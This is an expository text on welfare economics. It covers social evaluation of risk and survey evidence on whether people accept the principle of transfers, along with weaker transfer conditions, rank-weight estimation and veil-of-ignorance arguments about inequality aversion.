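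The problem matters most for past generations, who face no risk. It seems odd for a decision about future risks to depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Fleurbaey answers that it may be reasonable to worry about falling below one's ancestors. Under his rank-weighted criteria, later generations may take any risk as long as they remain better off than earlier ones in every state. He compares this to sustainability.

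Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, ask for less than Fleurbaey's condition. They require only that the utilities of the dead never change the ranking of policies for the living. Among expected equally distributed equivalents, this leaves the utilitarian form and a multiplicative one. The geometric mean shows how the multiplicative form works. If Bob's utility is certain, the expected geometric mean is

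√(Bob's utility) × (expected square root of Ann's utility),

so Bob's level never affects how Ann's options compare. But society ranks her gambles by the expected square root, and therefore refuses some that she would accept. For the exchange above, it would count her even chance of 4.05 or 0.05 as only 1.25 for certain. The method also works only if utilities stay within a limited range, which here means that they cannot be negative.

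Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, account for the fairness of lotteries by letting a person's final situation depend on what could have happened to her as well as on what did. One example averages her actual and expected utility. With equal weights, the loser of Fair Lottery counts as ¼ and the winner as ¾, whereas under Fixed Winner they count as 0 and 1. Dominance no longer conflicts with Diamond's view, because the two policies now lead to different final situations.

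The axioms include dominance, the Pareto principle once the state is known, and the requirement that people who face no risk and are unaffected by the choice never influence it. Only two families of criteria satisfy these axioms and some technical conditions.

Additive criteria sum a value for each person in each state. If that value is the square root of the adjusted utility, Shared Fate and Fair Lottery both average 0.68 and Fixed Winner averages 0.5. This ranks Fair Lottery above Fixed Winner, as Diamond requires, but no symmetric additive criterion can rank Shared Fate and Fair Lottery differently. If such a criterion also follows people's expected utilities when there is no inequality, the sum for each person must be a function of her expected utility alone. The same function applies when there is inequality, so the criterion is purely ex ante.

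The exponential family can distinguish between all three policies. One version adds a constant to each adjusted utility and takes the expected geometric mean. If the constant is 0.1 and we subtract it again at the end, Shared Fate is worth 0.50, Fair Lottery 0.45 and Fixed Winner 0.23. This criterion ranks policies by expected utility when there is no inequality, and it responds to inequality both before and after the toss. However, it is undefined if any adjusted utility is −0.1 or below. It also still makes society more cautious about a risk when some people are unaffected than when the people taking the risk are the whole population, although it no longer matters how well off the unaffected people are.

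## Checking the assumptions against people's judgements

Most of the rankings in the earlier sections assume that anyone who cares about equality approves of every progressive transfer. Many also use formulas from the theory of risk, and so assume that an attitude to gambles can represent an attitude to inequality. Economists have tested both assumptions by asking people, usually students, to compare short lists of incomes.

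### The transfer that students rejected

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, questioned 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany. The students had some training in economics but had not studied how to measure inequality. One question asked which of these two lists was more unequal:

(1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13).

Moving one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 turns the first list into the second, so the second is more equal by the principle of transfers. Only 35 per cent of the students agreed, while 42 per cent thought the second list was more unequal and 22 per cent saw no difference. When a later question described such a transfer in words, 60 per cent said that inequality had fallen. Most of those whose two answers conflicted showed no wish to change their first answer.

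Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated the questionnaire with 132 Polish students. 38 per cent approved of the transfer when it was presented in numbers, and 55 per cent when it was described in words. Only 23 per cent approved both times, close to the 21 per cent we would expect if the two answers were unrelated.

Jancewicz then interviewed ten of the students, nearly all of whom had given puzzling answers. Most had not noticed that the numerical question involved a transfer. They saw that the first list rises in equal steps, and that the second breaks the pattern and leaves the poorest person further behind the rest. The verbal principle sounded right to them because they had pictured an extreme case, and they did not like the idea of a poor person giving to someone even poorer. When they learned that their two answers conflicted, they reluctantly gave up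 either the principle or the numerical answer. One student kept both, and called moving money to poorer people fair "except in the case here".

### Which transfers people accept

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, bring together five later studies, with between 134 and 653 students each, that used the starting list (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). Approval depended on who took part in the transfer:

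| One unit moves from | To | Share who saw inequality fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 54–80% |
| 30 | 5 | 47–71% |
| 20 | 5 | 40–58% |
| 9 | 5 | 33–58% |

*Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* (Amiel, Cowell and Slottje, 2004) found some of the lowest approval rates, among economics students at 17 American universities. The highest came from a 2009 study by Amiel, Cowell and Wulf Gaertner, in the version that asked students to judge as outside observers.

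Between 10 and 26 per cent of the students followed the principle in every question, a small minority but too many to be explained by chance. *Attitudes towards Risk and Inequality* (Amiel and Cowell, 2002) covered 587 students in seven countries, and 17 per cent of them followed the principle in all six questions. If each student's answers had been unrelated to one another, under 4 per cent would have done so.

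Aymeric and Magdalou also ran their own survey in January 2021, with 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Participants compared lists of five incomes before and after one unit moved from a richer person to a poorer one, for all ten possible pairs of people. They could also mark the two lists as equivalent, or use that answer if they could not decide. Four test questions set an unequal list against complete equality, and only 448 people answered all four correctly. Their judgements of the list after the transfer were:

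| Transfer | Less unequal | Equivalent or undecided | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| To the poorest from someone else | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| From the richest to someone else | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between two people in the middle | 39% | 42% | 18% |

Aymeric and Magdalou write that up to 60 per cent of respondents reject standard transfers, but that figure includes neutral answers. Inequality aversion as defined here requires only that people never judge a progressive transfer to make a distribution worse, so a neutral answer is compatible with it. By this standard, 14 per cent of all the answers from these 448 people violate the principle, as do 20 per cent of all the answers from the full sample.

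Some of those answers are probably mistakes. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest doesn't widen the gap between any two people, yet in 8 per cent of the answers people judged the result more unequal. If such mistakes are about as common in the other rows, roughly ten of the 18 percentage points in the last row reflect a real objection.

The survey also suggests that people care more about helping the poorest than about taking from the richest. Participants on the far left showed this most clearly, approving of 65 per cent of the transfers in the second row but only 48 per cent of those in the third. On the far right the figures were 56 and 55 per cent. When the survey described the principles in words, however, it found no reliable difference in support between solidarity among the recipients and solidarity among the donors.

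### Transfers that leave nobody behind

Pigou and Dalton's early work left room for several versions of the principle of transfers, as Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, point out. They consider the version that later theory adopted possibly inappropriate, given how people seem to perceive inequality. Chateauneuf and Moyes offer three weaker versions, which ask the people around the donor or the recipient to take part as well. Each can be illustrated with B = (2, 6, 8, 12):

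| Who takes part | Example | Ranking it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone up to some rank gains the same amount, and everyone from some higher rank up gives the same amount | (3, 7, 7, 11) | No gap between two people widens |
| One person gains, and the donor and everyone richer give the same amount | (2, 7, 7.5, 11.5) | Nobody's deprivation grows |
| The recipient and everyone poorer gain the same amount, and one person gives | (2.5, 6.5, 7, 12) | Nobody's satisfaction grows |

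Satisfaction, the counterpart of deprivation, adds up the gaps between a person and everyone poorer. In the second example, the person with 2 is now further behind the next person but closer to the two richest. Her gaps to richer people still total 20, so her deprivation is unchanged.

For each row, Chateauneuf and Moyes prove a counterpart of the equal-mean theorem. If x and y have the same mean and the same number of people, the following statements are equivalent:

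1. A chain of transfers of this kind leads from y to x.
2. The corresponding ranking places x at least as high as y.
3. Every set of rank weights in a corresponding class gives x at least as much welfare as y.

These are the classes described in the section on rank weights. For gaps, the poorest fraction p must have a total weight of at least p. To see why the third statement then implies the second, take the weights 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 1/4. They meet this condition, and with them

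W(x) = μ − ¼(x₃ − x₂).

If these weights give x at least as much welfare as y, then x's middle gap is no wider than y's. Similar weights isolate each of the other gaps.

Chateauneuf and Moyes also examine single transfers between two people when the richest and the poorest person each have an income nobody else has. Only a transfer from the richest to the poorest keeps every gap from widening. A transfer must come from the richest to avoid increasing anyone's deprivation, and must go to the poorest to avoid increasing anyone's satisfaction. The rows of the French results differ in these same ways, and the most demanding kind of transfer, from the richest to the poorest, received the most approval.

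A weaker condition ranks fewer pairs. Chateauneuf and Moyes doubt that the gap criterion in particular would often rank real distributions, and suggest using these criteria as a first step before choosing an index. Magdalou and Moyes apply the idea in the second row to welfare comparisons, where an improvement requires taking the same amount from each of the richer people.

### Estimating weights from the answers

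A sum of utilities cannot separate the three conditions from the full principle, but rank weights can. Aymeric and Magdalou therefore estimated the rank weights of each of the 448 participants, using two numerical fitting methods:

| Condition the weights satisfy | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 76% | 77% |
| Satisfaction | 57% | 64% |
| Deprivation | 23% | 55% |
| Every progressive transfer | 10% | 36% |

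The two methods give similar results for the weakest condition but very different results for the strongest. The results also depend on the model. When Aymeric and Magdalou fitted the single-parameter Ginis instead, between 81 and 97 per cent of participants appeared to accept every progressive transfer. Weights in that family can only fall steadily or rise steadily with rank, so anyone who likes most transfers counts as accepting them all. Estimates based on the same answers can therefore range from a tenth of people accepting the principle to nearly everyone.

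The median parameter was 2.23 by the first method and 2.04 by the second, close to the value of 2 that gives the ordinary Gini coefficient. Individuals differed widely, with a quarter below 1.31 and a quarter above 6.31 by the first method. The single-parameter Ginis rank B above C = (3, 4, 7, 14) when the parameter is below about 3.4, so the median participant would prefer B and at least a quarter would prefer C.

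Rank weights fitted the answers better than a power utility function for about 70 per cent of participants. This counts in favour of the Gini family over the Atkinson family, but every transfer was one unit and no income exceeded 18, so the study was a weak test of whether the level of income matters. The median utility function corresponds to an Atkinson parameter of 0.31 by one fitting method and 0.74 by the other. The average is near 3 in the surveys that Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite, so the way researchers ask about inequality can affect the estimate more than the choice of fitting method.

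### Doubling incomes and copying populations

The 1992 questionnaire also tested whether people hold the relative or the absolute view of inequality. It asked respondents to compare (5, 8, 10) first with (10, 16, 20) and then with (10, 13, 15). Jancewicz reports that 37 per cent of the original sample answered both questions in line with the relative view and 17 per cent in line with the absolute view. In Poland, 16 per cent gave answers in line with the relative view and 26 per cent in line with the absolute view.

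Another 24 per cent of the Polish students answered "the same" both times, which implies that (10, 16, 20) and (10, 13, 15) are equally unequal. Some of them had meant "I don't know". When Jancewicz asked students who had answered this way to rank all three lists together, most placed the lists at different levels. Asking about one pair at a time can therefore miss preferences that a slightly longer task would reveal.

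The assumption that copying the population leaves inequality unchanged had more support. In the original sample, 58 per cent thought that (5, 5, 8, 8, 10, 10) was as unequal as (5, 8, 10), and 31 per cent thought it was less unequal. The Polish students who held the second view explained that everyone in the larger group has someone in the same position, so nobody is alone.

Two questions tested whether adding the same people to both societies leaves their order unchanged, as a sum of utilities requires. Students compared the incomes (4, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 10), and then compared the same lists after two people with incomes of 7 were added to each. In the original sample, 57 per cent gave the same answer both times. This does not show that they think additively, because someone judging by the Gini coefficient would also give the same answer both times. Subtracting each income in the first list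 from 14 gives the second list, so the two have equal Gini coefficients before and after the additions.

In a final set of questions, students compared (5, 5, 5, 10), (5, 5, 10, 10) and (5, 10, 10, 10) in pairs, as a check on consistency. About 11 per cent of the original sample and 12 per cent of the Polish one gave answers that no ranking could satisfy. Of the 27 possible sets of answers, 14 are inconsistent, so random answers would have been inconsistent about half the time. Most students evidently had some ordering in mind, even if it was not the Lorenz ordering.

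### Ranking societies as lotteries

William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 gave a reason why attitudes to risk should guide judgements about inequality. Someone who must choose between societies without knowing which position she will occupy cannot favour her own interests. If she considers every position equally likely, each society is a lottery over positions, and if she maximises expected utility, she chooses the society with the highest average utility. The curvature of u, which describes her caution about gambles, then also determines how much inequality she accepts. This impartial-observer argument is separate from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which relies on the Pareto principle and does not assume that anyone is ignorant of her position.

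John Rawls rejected the assumption of equal probabilities, arguing that people behind a veil of ignorance have no basis for assigning probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst position. Harsanyi replied that it is unreasonable to ignore all but the worst outcome under uncertainty, and that people who did so in daily life could hardly cross a road.

Another objection is that an observer's imaginary gamble may not give the poorest person in a society a reason to accept her position. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the chance of losing in return for a chance of winning, but the poorest person may never have had such a chance. A defender can answer that the veil is only a device for giving everyone's interests equal weight. The defender then needs a separate argument for using the observer's appetite for risk to decide how much one person's gain can compensate for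 another's loss.

Even people who accept the argument may disagree about societies such as A = (1, 6, 8, 13) and C, because impartial observers can differ in their attitudes to risk.

Michaeli, in *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'*, tries to obtain a complete ranking without choosing a single observer. Michaeli considers all observers who want more income, dislike risk, grow no less cautious about proportional gambles as they become richer, and have a utility that falls without limit as income approaches zero. Each observer compares a society with a guaranteed income w. There are two ways to combine their verdicts:

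- **Everyone must accept.** A society passes at w only if every observer prefers it to w. For any w above the lowest income, some observer is cautious enough to refuse, so societies rank by their lowest income, as in maximin.
- **Everyone must reject.** A society fails at w only if no observer prefers it to w. The observer with logarithmic utility is the least cautious in the group, so if she refuses, everyone does. Societies then rank by their geometric mean.

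The first rule ranks C first, with a lowest income of 3. The second rule ranks D = (2, 7, 7, 16) first with 6.29, ahead of C with 5.86, B with 5.83 and A with 5.00.

Michaeli's result shows how extremely risk-averse an observer must be to favour maximin, but it still depends on which observer we choose. The logarithm is at the boundary of the group only because the condition on incomes near zero excludes the square root. If we admitted every increasing concave function, the second rule would rank societies by their mean.

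Evidence about actual gambles also leaves the question open. Michaeli cites studies that put relative risk aversion, which plays the same role as the Atkinson parameter, near 1 or near 2. In another study, of people's insurance choices, the median estimate is 0.37 and the mean is 97. An Atkinson ranking puts B above C when the parameter is 0.37 and C above B when it is 1 or more, so the order depends on whose risk aversion, or which average, is used to represent the population.

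### Choosing for oneself and judging for others

A choice behind a veil can reflect both caution about one's own position and a dislike of living among unequal incomes. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman separated the two in a 2005 study in which people chose between imaginary societies on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. In the first part, the grandchild's income was a matter of chance, and people's choices gave a median relative risk aversion of between 2 and 3. In the second part, the grandchild's income was known, so only the inequality around the grandchild was at stake. Many people gave up some of that income for a more equal society, which someone concerned only with the grandchild's own income would never do. The two attitudes are therefore distinct, but they are related, since women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality.

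Bosmans and Schokkaert designed a 2004 study to compare the judgements of an outside observer, who has no position in the society, with choices behind a veil of ignorance and choices about purely individual risk. Jancewicz describes a related 2009 study in which Traub and colleagues asked people to rank distributions both out of self-concern and as social planners.

An earlier experiment, published by Stefan Traub, Christian Seidl, Ulrich Schmidt and Vittoria Levati in 2005, shows how much the role can matter. Participants ranked income distributions once as people who would receive one of the incomes and once as umpires. When they knew the probabilities, about half were more averse to inequality as umpires, a quarter were less averse and a quarter did not change. When they did not know the probabilities, about half were less averse as umpires, a quarter were more averse and a quarter did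 not change. The change of role should have made little difference if attitudes to risk could stand in for attitudes to inequality.

In *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, Amiel and Cowell start from the axioms and compare how changes to a list of incomes affect its perceived inequality and perceived risk. In their 2002 study, they suggest that a weaker transfer principle might suit both kinds of judgement, requiring only that inequality, or risk, rise when a small amount moves from the lowest income to the highest.

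### From answers to axioms

The principle of transfers does not accurately describe how people compare lists of incomes. Few people follow it in every question, and their departures follow a pattern that the weaker conditions largely capture. Whether people *ought* to accept the principle depends on their reasons for departing from it. A student who objects that the poorest person falls further behind has given a reason against the principle, unlike one who missed the transfer or liked the even spacing of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13).

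Even that objection need not trouble a utilitarian, because she approves of the transfer for the good it does, and the questionnaires asked which list was more unequal, not which was better. The answers are more troubling for a planner whose concave u is meant to express a dislike of inequality itself, since many people who share that dislike do not think the transfer reduces inequality.

The impartial-observer argument can still hold as a norm despite the experiments on roles. Vickrey and Harsanyi could say that an umpire who departs from what she would choose behind the veil is making a mistake, and no survey could refute that. But the experiments do undermine the common practice of using a risk-aversion estimate from insurance or investment data as a measure of society's inequality aversion, unless the analyst also defends the argument that connects the two.

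Descriptive evidence has a more direct use when a statistical office publishes an index. Aymeric and Magdalou told their participants that inequality indicators should reflect the views of members of society as far as possible. On that view, it matters how people understand the index. The Gini coefficient falls whenever money moves from a richer person to a poorer one in the middle of the distribution without changing their ranks. Yet even among the participants who passed every test question, only 39 per cent of answers called such a transfer a reduction in inequality.
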